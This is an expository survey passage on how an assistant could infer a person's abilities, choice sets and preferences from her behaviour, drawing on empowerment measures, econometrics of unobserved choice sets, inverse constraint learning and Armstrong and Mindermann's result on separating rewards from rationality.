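The Empower method trains an assistant on finished programs, without anyone rating suggestions. It cuts a program at a random point and has a language model compute how probable the real continuation was, given the text before the cut. It keeps the longest stretch of the continuation whose probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to produce that stretch. After `for i in`, for example, the word `range` may be easy to predict but the number inside the brackets may not be, so a training example might end at the opening bracket.

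Predictability stands in for low empowerment because of an inequality. The information that her next piece of text carries about the future text can't exceed the entropy of that piece:

$$I(\text{next text};\text{future text}) \le H(\text{next text}).$$

If an observer can already guess what a programmer will type, the entropy of her text is low, and so is her influence by typing it. But high entropy doesn't imply high influence, because the name she gives a variable may be hard to guess and still make no difference to anything that comes later. Ellis and colleagues also estimated the entropy from a single continuation, which they described as a rough approximation.

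This method does not represent the programmer's ability. The language model predicts what usually comes next in text like hers, so an expert and a beginner who have typed the same lines get the same suggestion. The assistant will supply a standard sorting routine, because it is predictable, whether or not she could have written it herself. That may not matter for routine code, since both programmers save time, but it would matter more to a beginner who was trying to learn to write it.

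A household robot built this way would act on habits. In their simulations, Ellis and colleagues set the threshold at a probability of about 80%. At that threshold, the robot would take the woman to the kitchen if she went there 90% of the time, but would wait for instructions if she went to her favourite room only 50% of the time. The method assigns no value to a stairlift.

In the simulations, the language model Gemma played the programmer on 554 contest problems. After each suggestion, Gemma could accept, reject or finish, and then type a little text of its own. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the assistant models, training with Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. Gemma had also written the solutions in the training data, so the simulations test how well an assistant fits one artificial programmer.

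The study with 18 people is more informative. Each participant worked on a contest problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, and neither participants nor researchers knew which assistant was which. The researchers used a much looser threshold here, about 6% probability, which participants in a pilot had preferred.

| Measure | Empower | Ordinary model with a length cap |
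|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, and they support the view that people waste less effort on an assistant that stops early. They show that participants kept more of what the assistant wrote, but not that participants could do more with its help. Part of the advantage may come from the suggestions being shorter.

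### Power over goals she may never have had

Heitzig and Potham started from possible goals, and this brings their measure closer to ability as the previous section defined it. In their 2025 version, the robot first lists events that a person might want, such as being in the studio within the next hour. For each goal $g$ it predicts how she would act if she had it, and computes the probability $V_g$ that she would succeed. Her power is

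$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more. Suppose one woman can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, all four of them different. With $\zeta = 2$, the first woman has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit and the second has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. With $\zeta = 1$, both would have 1 bit.

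If the woman in the house acts perfectly on each goal, then $W = \log_2(3 + p^\zeta)$, where $p$ is again her success rate on the stairs. With $\zeta = 2$, $W$ is 1.58 bits when she never succeeds, 1.70 when she succeeds half the time, 1.93 when she succeeds nine times in ten, and 2 when she always succeeds. These values are close to those for ordinary empowerment.

People don't act perfectly, however, and Heitzig and Potham represent this with two parameters. The first, $\nu$ (nu), is the probability that she acts from habit. The rest of the time she chooses deliberately but can make mistakes, which become rarer as the second parameter, $\beta$, increases. $\beta$ plays the same role as in Theorem 3.1. If she can reach all four rooms and never acts from habit, then with $\beta = 5$ she goes to the intended room 98% of the time and her power is 1.94 bits. With $\beta = 2$ she does so only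 71% of the time and her power drops to 1.02 bits, although her physical ability and the house are unchanged.

A robot that maximized ordinary empowerment would give people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham count confusion as a loss of power, so their robot sensibly stops at about $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options, or roughly six when $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$. Beyond that, a person's mistakes harm her more than the extra choice helps her.

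Habit can lower the value the robot assigns to an unexercised option, just as inability can. Suppose she can climb the stairs, acts from habit half the time, and has the 50/30/20 habits. If she wanted to be in the studio, she would get there only when she wasn't acting from habit, so $V_g$ would be 0.5. The robot would assign the same value to a woman with no such habits whose knee gives way on half her attempts. In general, $V_g$ for the studio is $(1-\nu)p$, where $\nu$ is the probability that she acts from habit and $p$ is the probability that she gets upstairs when she tries. A lift improves only $p$.

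| Measure | She can climb | She succeeds half the time | She can't climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential empowerment | 2 bits | 1.70 bits | 1.58 bits |
| AvE, counting final states | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
| AvE, variance of final states | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Effective empowerment, 50/30/20 split | 1.49 bits | 1.49 bits | 1.49 bits |
| Effective empowerment, 90/5/5 split | 0.57 bits | 0.57 bits | 0.57 bits |
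| Heitzig–Potham power, no habits or mistakes | 2 bits | 1.70 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Heitzig–Potham power, habit half the time | 0.67 bits | 0.49 bits | 0.43 bits |

Most rows show different results for a woman who can climb the stairs and one who can't, but only because each woman's success rate on the stairs was an input to the calculation.

The Heitzig–Potham rows also need $\nu$, her habits and $\beta$ for a goal that she may never have pursued. Heitzig and Potham suggested that a robot might estimate $\beta$ from observation, but her hours downstairs only show how she behaves when she wants to be downstairs. They chose some other assumptions for the incentives these create. For instance, they assumed that the modelled person expects the worst from the robot within the limits of what it has promised, because this gives the robot a reason to make promises. In their experiment, the simulated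 person was programmed to be unable to open a door herself. In all five training runs, a robot fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without knowing where she wanted to go.

In a household with several people, a wrong estimate can also lead a robot to help her too little. In the 2026 version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham require that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one counts as an improvement. If the robot wrongly infers that she can climb, it will rate her as more powerful than she is and give her needs less weight than it should.

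Even with correct success rates, the measures can rank the same options differently. Suppose the assistant could give a woman who can't climb stairs either the stairlift or a lamp with eight colours that she can set from any room. The lamp adds 3 bits to her potential empowerment and the lift adds 0.42. If the goals on the list are only to be in particular rooms, the lamp adds nothing to her Heitzig–Potham power. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that the gap between the measures can be arbitrarily large. They also described an interface rewired so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome. For example, if all the lift's buttons were wrongly labelled, an observer could still work out from her destination which room she had wanted, but she would never arrive there.

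In simulations of randomly generated environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. They also noted that results about the robot's model of a person apply to the real person only to the extent that the model is accurate. If a woman has never set out for the studio, the robot has no attempts to check its model against.

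## Why choices alone do not reveal which options were available

Economists often know what a person chose but not her *choice set*, the options actually available to her when she chose. A shopper who never buys a certain computer may dislike it, or she may not know that it exists. Sometimes the information exists but is missing from the data, as when a study of college enrolment doesn't record which colleges admitted each student. In other cases, the choice set is smaller than the range on sale because the person considered only a few of the options.

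The usual way of inferring people's preferences from their choices requires knowing which options they had. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) describes the two extremes. If a person could have chosen anything on the menu, we can infer that she prefers her choice to the other options. We can infer nothing about her preferences if only one option was available to her.

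### One choice rate, many explanations

The economist Charles Manski (1977) built unobserved choice sets into a general model of choice. In this model, the probability that a person chooses option $j$ is a sum over all the choice sets $C$ she might have:

$$P(j) = \sum_{C} P(C)\,P(j \mid C).$$

Each term is the probability that she has a particular choice set times the probability that she picks $j$ from it. Sets that don't contain $j$ add zero to the sum.

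Suppose the woman in the house goes into her garden on 5% of days. Perhaps the garden is always open to her and she wants to go out on 5% of days. Or perhaps the path is safe for her on only 10% of days, and she goes out on half of those. Both explanations give 5%, and so does any other case where the share of days she can go out, multiplied by the share of those days she chooses to, is 0.05. An assistant that made the path safe every day would achieve nothing in the first case but might raise her visits to 50% of days in the second.

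It would do so only if she wanted to go out just as often on days when the path was unsafe. The term $P(j \mid C)$ describes her choices on days when she has the set $C$, and she may feel differently on other days. If ice makes the path unsafe and she dislikes the cold, clearing the ice will add few visits.

### Twenty days without a visit

The studio is a harder case than the garden, because she never goes there at all. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that she is unable to reach it, and then watches her for 20 days without seeing a visit. If she is unable, a record like this is certain. If she is able and would choose the studio on a fraction $w$ of days, independently from day to day, the record has probability $(1-w)^{20}$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is unable is now

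$$P(\text{unable} \mid \text{no visits}) = \frac{1}{1+(1-w)^{20}}.$$

The answer depends almost entirely on $w$:

| How often an able woman would choose the studio | Probability that she is unable, after 20 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of days | 0.997 | above 0.999 |
| 5% of days | 0.74 | above 0.999 |
| 1% of days | 0.55 | 0.975 |
| 0.1% of days | 0.505 | 0.59 |
| Never | 0.5 | 0.5 |

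What an assistant concludes about whether a woman can get to the studio depends on how often it assumes she would go if she could. Suppose she doesn't visit for 20 days. An assistant that expected a visit every four days will be almost certain that she can't get there, but one that expected a visit every hundred days will have learned almost nothing.

A longer record helps in the middle rows only because the calculation treats $w$ as known, and a real assistant would be unsure of it. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% probability that she is unable to visit the studio, 25% that she is able and likely to visit on a quarter of days, and 25% that she is able but has no interest in it. After 20 days without a visit, the assistant can practically rule out the second possibility, and the probability that she is unable rises to 67%. It stays there however long the assistant watches, because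 an unable woman and an uninterested one produce the same record, so the 67% reflects only the starting odds of 2 to 1 between those two possibilities.

### Two models that fit every choice

Watching how she responds when circumstances change doesn't necessarily help the assistant either. Economists often look at how purchases change with prices and incomes, but Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, proved that for any model in which consumers overlook some options, there is another in which they consider every option and make exactly the same choices. The result holds at every price and income, as long as changes in these don't alter which options each consumer considers.

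Their proof constructs the second model by mapping the values that a consumer places on the options she considers into the range from 0 to 1, keeping their order. It then adds all the options she overlooked and gives each a value between −2 and −1. Money left over after a purchase still raises the value of every option, but never by enough to lift an overlooked option above one she considers. The consumer in the second model therefore considers every option and rejects those that the consumer in the first model overlooked.

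Bhattacharya and Martin wanted to know how much money would compensate each consumer for a change in prices, and they showed that the answer is the same in both models. An economist who knows how demand responds to fees can therefore work out what the United Kingdom's 20% tax on private-school fees costs families without knowing which schools each family considered. If a family would never have picked a school, for whatever reason, a higher fee there does it no harm.

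The woman's assistant can't rely on this result, because a stairlift changes the choice set rather than a price. Bhattacharya and Martin also give an example of how purchases can fail to reveal people's losses when the choice set changes. With invented figures, suppose everyone takes a certain option while it is free. At any price up to \$10, 90% of people still take it, and the other 10% stop considering it. If those 10% valued the option at \$5 each, the average compensation needed for a rise to \$10 would be \$9.50. If they valued it at \$1,000 each, the average would be \$109. Purchases are identical in both cases, so even an economist who knew that exactly 10% had lost the option couldn't use them to tell the cases apart. Similarly, if the woman once used the studio and then became unable to reach it, her days downstairs can't show how much she lost.

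### Factors that affect only wants or only options

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, concludes that solving this problem requires either restrictions on the model or richer data. A common approach is an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some factor changes only what people want or only what they can do. Caplan, for example, assumes that threats change only what people want.

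The woman goes out to the garden on 5% of ordinary days. On some other days a neighbour clears the path, so she can certainly use it, and she goes out on half of those days. Suppose that clearing the path doesn't change how much she wants to go out, and that on ordinary days her wish to go out doesn't depend on the state of the path. Then she goes out on half of the days when she can, so the garden must be available to her on $0.05/0.50 = 10\%$ of ordinary days. But if the neighbour only clears the path in fine weather, the calculation is wrong, because fine weather also makes the garden more attractive.

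Economists who want to recover both preferences and choice sets usually need two kinds of exclusion restriction. They have to assume that some variable affects which options people choose from but not what they prefer, and that another affects what they prefer but not which options they choose from. Barseghyan and colleagues list several examples. A study of computer purchases assumed that advertising affects only which computers people know about, while a computer's features affect only how much people like it. A study of English hospitals assumed that distance affects which hospitals a doctor offers but not which one the patient prefers, while waiting times and death rates affect the patient's preference but not the doctor's offer.

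Such assumptions are easy to doubt. A patient with no car may care a lot about distance. In *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) question whether advertising only informs people. They also point out that prices may affect which options people look at, since shoppers have more reason to search when they expect to save money.

### Incentives large enough for anyone

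An incentive is meant to change what people want without changing their choice set. If an option becomes attractive enough, everyone who can take it will, so the share who take it approaches the share who have it in their choice set. Bhattacharya and Martin proved that as an option's price falls without limit, eventually becoming an ever larger payment for taking it, the choice rate tends to the probability that the option is in a consumer's choice set.

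In their example, a consumer chooses between an ordinary option and a special one with price $t$. A fraction $L$ of consumers have the special option in their choice set. At income $y$, the share who choose it is

$$q = \frac{L}{1+e^{2t-y}}.$$

If $L = 0.7$ and $y = 2$, 35% choose the special option at a price of 1, and 62% choose it when it is free. A payment of 1 raises the share to 69%, and a payment of 2 raises it to just under 70%, where it levels off. An economist who didn't know $L$ could infer it from this plateau.

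The plateau shows what share of consumers have the special option only if almost every consumer would prefer it to all the others for some finite payment, as Bhattacharya and Martin assume. Without that assumption, the rates could be the same if every consumer could take the special option but 30% would refuse it for any sum. Caplan's gun-to-the-head test has the same problem. The plateau also doesn't show which people lack the option. Real incentives are limited too, and a later section describes experiments that use them.

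### Changing the menu

Adding or removing options provides another kind of evidence, usually applied to the psychology of attention. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl describe a group of theorists, including Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) on "revealed attention", who use such changes to limit which preferences and choice sets could explain a person's choices.

Suppose a café offers soup, salad and pie, and a customer always orders soup. When the café drops pie, she switches to salad. Someone with fixed tastes who considers every dish would still order soup. So if her tastes are fixed, the set of dishes she considers must have changed. If removing a dish she hadn't noticed wouldn't change which others she considers, she must have noticed the pie and rejected it in favour of the soup.

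This inference works only if her choice changes after an option she never chose is removed, which is unusual. If she still orders soup after the pie is removed, the researcher can't tell whether she had noticed the pie. Stronger conclusions require observing choices from many more menus. In a model by Manzini and Mariotti (2014), a researcher can work out both a person's preferences and her probability of noticing each option, but only by seeing her choose from every possible menu. With ten options, there are more than a thousand possible menus.

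Repeated choices from an unchanged set can also help. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) relies on at least three choices by each person. Someone who picks three different items probably has a larger choice set than someone who picks the same item three times. But a year of the woman's choices is consistent both with her having only three rooms to choose from and with her having four but liking one much less than the others.

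In research on attention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use "consideration" for anything that determines whether an option is in the set a person chooses from. An option may be outside that set because she never noticed it, because searching takes too much effort, or because something prevents her from taking it. If a method showed that the studio was outside the woman's choice set, an assistant would still not know whether she needs a lift or a reminder that the room is there.

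### When responses to prices don't match

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a way to do without exclusion restrictions in some common models. In the simplest, each customer has a default, such as last year's insurance plan. She either keeps it without considering the alternatives or compares all the plans. Whether she compares them depends only on how bad the default has become, because she doesn't look at the rival plans until she starts comparing.

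Suppose 20% of customers are awake and 30% of those choose a rival plan, so 6% of all customers switch. The rivals then cut their prices by \$100, and the share of awake customers who choose a rival rises to 40%, which raises total switching to 8%. If the default plan had instead become \$100 more expensive, the price gap would be the same, so 40% of awake customers would again choose a rival. If 16% of all customers switched in this case, the extra switching must have come from customers whom the price rise woke up. Since 16% is twice 8%, the share who were awake must have doubled, from 20% to 40%. An economist could infer this doubling from the switching rates alone, but to find the actual shares she would also need to know the share at some price, such as a default price so high that everyone wakes up.

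Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the approach in a laboratory, where participants chose from known subsets of ten goods. From the choices alone, they accurately estimated the probability that each good had been available. They then applied the approach to Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme, in which more than 90% of members stay in the same plan. Members might stay because they find changing plans burdensome or because they don't look at the alternatives. The reason matters for a proposal to move people automatically to cheaper plans and let them opt out. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimated that moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, but moving only people who would save at least \$300 would bring large ones.

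The calculation assumes that attentive customers care only about the price gap. Bhattacharya and Martin gave an example in which income also matters. Every consumer considers all three options, but demand for one good can respond twice as strongly to the price of a second good as demand for the second responds to the price of the first. An economist who assumed that income didn't matter would wrongly conclude that consumers were overlooking something, so the conclusion about options again depends on an assumption about wants. The method also can't be used for an option that nobody chooses at any price in the data, because there are no responses to measure.

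### Settling for a range

Barseghyan and colleagues made weaker assumptions and accepted a less exact answer. They studied 111,890 American households that bought car insurance and chose a deductible, the part of any claim that the household pays itself. The company offered deductibles of \$100, \$200, \$250, \$500 and \$1,000. They assumed only that each household chose from at least three of these five. A household that chooses the best option in its set must then have picked one of its three favourites among the five, because its set leaves out at most two.

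This limits how much the households could dislike risk but does not give an exact value. At the average level of risk aversion, a household facing a 10% chance of losing \$1,000 would pay between \$62 and \$307 on top of the expected loss of \$100 to avoid the risk. When Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that choice sets were random draws, the range shrank to between \$115 and \$117. Most of that precision came from the added assumption, which the data contradicted.

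Barseghyan and colleagues also concluded that at least 76% of households must have been choosing from fewer than five deductibles. Much of the evidence comes from the \$200 deductible, which 15.2% of households chose. For every household, moving from \$100 to \$200 saved exactly as much in premiums as moving from \$200 to \$250. Suppose that saving is \$10. A household that cares only about average cost should prefer \$200 to \$100 only if its chance of a claim is below 10%, because it would pay \$100 more if it made a claim. It should prefer \$200 to \$250 only if its chance of a claim is above 20%, because the higher deductible adds just \$50. No household can meet both conditions, so \$200 is never the best of the five. Barseghyan and colleagues found that \$200 was also never the best choice for virtually every household at any reasonable level of risk aversion.

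The households that chose \$200 may therefore not have considered \$100 or \$250. But this conclusion depends on a theory of what people want from insurance. If a household felt that \$200 was a sensible middle amount, it could have considered all five options and still chosen \$200.

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021), as Bhattacharya and Martin report, warn in their survey of the field that an economist who knows people's preferences but not their choice sets may still be unable to predict how they will respond to a change. Crawford and colleagues also developed a method that estimates preferences from options known to be in a person's choice set. For the woman in the house, these would be the rooms she has used, provided her abilities haven't changed. The assistant could learn whether she prefers the kitchen to the bedroom, but not how either compares with the studio.

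### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Researchers in machine learning face the same problem when they try to learn what a person avoids. *Inverse constraint learning* uses demonstrations of a task to infer constraints, meaning states or actions that the demonstrator had to avoid. The algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) receives a model of the environment, a reward function and demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator follows each possible path with a probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the path's total reward. Ruling out high-reward paths that she never took makes the paths she did take more probable, so the algorithm picks the constraint that rules out the paths with the greatest total probability without forbidding any demonstration.

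Suppose the algorithm is given a reward function that values all four rooms of the house equally. Without a constraint, it predicts that she will be in the studio on a quarter of days. If she doesn't visit the studio for 20 days, that record is $(4/3)^{20}$, or about 315, times as probable with a constraint on the studio as without one. If the reward function instead gives the studio a value 3.5 lower than the other rooms, the algorithm predicts visits on only 1% of days without a constraint, and the same record is only 1.2 times as probable with one. These calculations are the same as those for the 20 days above, with the reward function in place of $w$.

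The reward has to come from outside the algorithm. If the algorithm could choose the reward too, it could explain the empty studio by giving the room a low enough value, and no constraint would be needed. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Hugessen and colleagues (2024) that, for some kinds of constraint, learning constraints from a single task reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

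Scobee and Sastry suggest taking the reward either from a generic goal, such as reaching the destination quickly, or from earlier behaviour. They learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from the paths people took later. An assistant that knew the woman before she hurt her knee could likewise learn her tastes from what she did then, as long as they had stayed the same. Demonstrations of several tasks can also help if one constraint applies to all of them. If she avoids the stairs when she wants to paint, when the telephone rings upstairs and when her cat is stuck in the studio, a dislike of painting can't explain her behaviour. But the assistant must already know what she wanted on each occasion.

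A learned constraint may also mix inability with other reasons for avoiding something. Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint covers anything infeasible or prohibited. In their car example, the engine limits how fast the car can accelerate, and the driver keeps to a 100 km/h speed limit. The algorithm would treat both as constraints, although the driver could choose to break the speed limit.

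### A learned constraint can be the wrong one

Even with the correct reward, inverse constraint learning may not find the true constraint. Qadri and colleagues consider a driver who crosses a forest without hitting a tree. The true constraint is the position of the tree, but a careful driver also avoids every combination of position and speed from which a crash is unavoidable. Engineers call this larger set, which includes the tree itself, a *backward reachable tube*. A driver told to avoid the tree and a driver told to avoid the whole tube will drive the same way, because entering the tube means hitting the tree, so their demonstrations can't show which instruction they had. Qadri and colleagues proved that an idealized version of inverse constraint learning recovers the tube.

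The tube depends on the vehicle. Suppose a car travels straight towards the tree at 20 metres per second. If it can slow by 5 metres per second every second, it needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. A car with better brakes, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, needs only 25 metres. A constraint learned from the first car would keep the second out of 15 metres of road that it could use safely.

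The woman's trouble with the stairs could work the same way. She may be able to climb them but always fall on the way down, so she never goes up. The algorithm then marks the whole upper floor as forbidden, although she fails only on the way down. If someone fitted a handrail that made the descent safe, the learned constraint would be out of date.

### Which mistakes about the choice set are costly

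A robot that learns rewards from a person's choices has to assume which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) examined what happens when this assumption is wrong in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one she noticed. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the same shelf. A robot that thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

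Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by how the robot's assumed choice set relates to the person's real one, and by whether the best option across both sets was actually available to the person. They left out cases where the person chooses something outside the robot's assumed set, because the error is then immediately detectable. This leaves five classes.

The experiment compared the classes on four simulated grids with patches of lava and a goal, using 24 trials per class. A simulated person showed the robot the best path in her choice set. The robot then inferred how much she cared about avoiding lava and about saving time, and planned its own path. *Regret* is how much less reward it earned than a robot that knew her real choice set.

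| Class | Robot's assumed choice set | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some options missing, some wrongly added | Yes | about 0 |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some options missing, some wrongly added | No | 2.06 |

The results for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the robot's set with hers turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that these errors cancel on average when each set is equally likely to be the robot's. A negative regret means the robot did better than it would have with the correct set, because the mistake happened to move its beliefs closer to the truth.

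B3 produced about nine times as much regret as B2 on average. In one B3 case, the person had only two paths, both long and full of lava, and she took the slightly better one. The robot wrongly assumed she could also have taken several shorter paths with less lava. Her choice was the worst in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that she preferred long paths through lava, the opposite of the truth. In B2, the robot's set includes everything she could have done, so it always contains the options she rejected as worse, which limits how wrong the robot can be. Extreme cases account for much of B3's average, since the worst trial had a regret of 24.7 and the median in every class was zero. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of the choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

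In the house, how much harm a mistake does depends on what the woman wants. Suppose she can't climb the stairs and the robot thinks she can. If she has no interest in the studio, the error belongs to A2 and does little harm on average. If the studio is where she most wants to be, the error belongs to B2, and the robot will underestimate how much she cares about painting.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That is sensible for a robot that learns rewards, but poor advice for one that tries to increase empowerment. Such a robot would assume the woman can already climb the stairs, so it would have no reason to install a stairlift. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could look for choices that make little sense given its assumed choice set, and ask the person whether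 that set is right. The woman's choices would give it no reason to ask, since staying downstairs makes sense for someone who can climb the stairs and doesn't want to paint.

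## Why behaviour does not separate values from rationality

Most of the methods in the previous section assume that a person picks her favourite of the available options, or close to it. But people procrastinate, misjudge risks and give up too early. If the assistant doesn't know how well the woman in the house pursues what she wants, it has to infer both her reward function and her planner from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two, however much of it an observer sees.

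They wrote the planner as a function $p$, so that a person with reward function $R$ has the policy $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. Their imaginary observer knows the transition function and the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Watching her longer would add nothing, because the observer can already predict everything she does. The observer still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

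Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ gives $p(R)=\pi$. The one-line proof uses the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The woman's days downstairs are therefore consistent with her loving painting, hating it, or having any other preferences.

### Three absurd explanations that fit perfectly

Suppose she goes to the kitchen every morning, the living room every afternoon and the bedroom every night. Armstrong and Mindermann gave a recipe for three planner-reward pairs that reproduce any such timetable:

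1. An *indifferent planner* with a reward of zero for everything. She wants nothing and follows the timetable automatically.
2. A *greedy planner*, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She earns 3 a day, the most she possibly could.
3. An *anti-greedy planner*, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She gets −3 a day, the worst possible result.

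| Planner | Reward for each step of her timetable | Reward for going to the studio instead | What an assistant that maximized her reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Anything, because nothing matters to her |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Leave her alone |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Disrupt her timetable, perhaps by carrying her to the studio |

Nobody would believe any of these explanations, but they predict her behaviour as well as a sensible one does, such as that she loves painting and overestimates her risk of falling. The sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits equally well, because a planner that pursues $R$ produces the same policy as one that works against $-R$.

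Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Watching a perfectly rational person in many environments can remove some of the uncertainty about her rewards. This doesn't necessarily help when her planner is unknown, because different combinations of planner and rewards can still fit her behaviour in all the environments together.

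### How badly an assistant could do

Regret is how much less reward an assistant's policy earns than the best possible policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on regret from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The bound holds because every reward function has an opposite. Suppose the assistant must choose where the woman spends the day. If she wants to paint, the studio is worth 1 and the living room −1, and if she hates painting, these values are reversed. An assistant that takes her to the studio has a regret of 0 if she wants to paint and 2, the largest possible, if she hates it. If it flips a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases. However it chooses, its expected regrets in the two cases add up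 to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

This is a bound on the worst case. An assistant could do much better on average if it had good reason to think that most people who own a studio like painting, but it couldn't get that reason from her behaviour alone.

### Does simplicity help?

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They argued that it doesn't rescue the inference, but only some steps of their argument are proofs:

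| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy under some planner | Proved |
| For any policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half the maximum regret | Proved by Everitt and colleagues for a similar setting |
| The three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved, if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly |
| Reversing both the true planner and the true reward function barely changes their complexity | Proved under the same condition |
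| The true pair is more complex than the absurd ones | Conjecture |

The third claim follows from how the absurd pairs are built. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits gives a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs need only a few more symbols than the policy. A proof sketch extends this to measures that also count a program's running time, but it needs an extra assumption for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

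Armstrong and Mindermann offered qualitative arguments for the conjecture. A realistic planner would have to record each bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and a person's judgement sometimes changes when they hear a new argument. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour, but they have not found one.

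These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for her behaviour, as the conjecture claims. That program might work out what she does from what she wants. If so, the indifferent planner would have to contain her true planner and reward function, plus a few symbols to disguise them, and the true pair would be slightly simpler. Even a slight difference can matter, because simplicity priors often halve a theory's probability for each extra bit, so a pair that is 10 bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely.

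The argument might also prove too much, since similar reasoning would imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, but an empty initial state and a "law" that lists every later event would fit that history equally well.

Physicists can test a proposed law with a new experiment, but no experiment can distinguish between the planner-reward pairs, because they all predict the same behaviour from the woman in every situation. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* adds that the purpose also differs, because people attribute preferences to someone in order to satisfy those preferences, not only to predict what she will do.

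Simplicity also barely separates the true pair from the reversed pair. Even if the true pair is the simplest, its description is shorter than the reversed pair's by only two minus signs. A programmer could just as easily describe a person as minimizing a cost as maximizing a reward, which would remove even that difference. An assistant that relied on simplicity might therefore be choosing between opposite goals on the basis of a few symbols in a programming language, though Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove that simplicity would lead it to an absurd answer.

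### Limits in the body and limits in the mind

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the transition function, so it already knows whether the woman's knee gives way on the stairs. A real assistant could find out by watching her try, because a failed attempt is visible whatever she wants. A success is even clearer evidence, because if she reaches the studio, she was able to reach it at least that once, however irrational she is.

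A cognitive limit is harder to detect. Suppose the house already has a lift, which starts only if she presses four buttons in the right order. She can press every button and the lift works, so the transition function allows her to reach the studio and her potential empowerment is 2 bits. But she never presses the right sequence. She may be unable to work it out, or she may not want to go upstairs. Her policy, which lists the button she would press in every situation, could be identical in both cases.

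Ability, as defined earlier, depends on what would happen if she tried. Trying to reach the studio with the lift means acting as she would if she wanted to be there. In the theorem's notation, this is $p(R_{\text{studio}})$, where $R_{\text{studio}}$ rewards her for being in the studio. Her behaviour shows the planner's output only for the reward function she actually has. If she has no interest in the studio, her behaviour fits both a planner that would have her press the right buttons if she wanted to paint and one that would have her press buttons at random. To compute her power, Heitzig and Potham's robot has to predict how she would act under reward functions she may not have.

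The ability problem overlaps with the theorem but is not just a special case of it. Even if the assistant knew that the woman always planned perfectly, it wouldn't know the transition function, so it couldn't tell whether she spent her days downstairs because of a bad knee or a lack of interest. If it knew everything about her body, it still couldn't tell whether she failed to use the lift because of confusion or a lack of interest.

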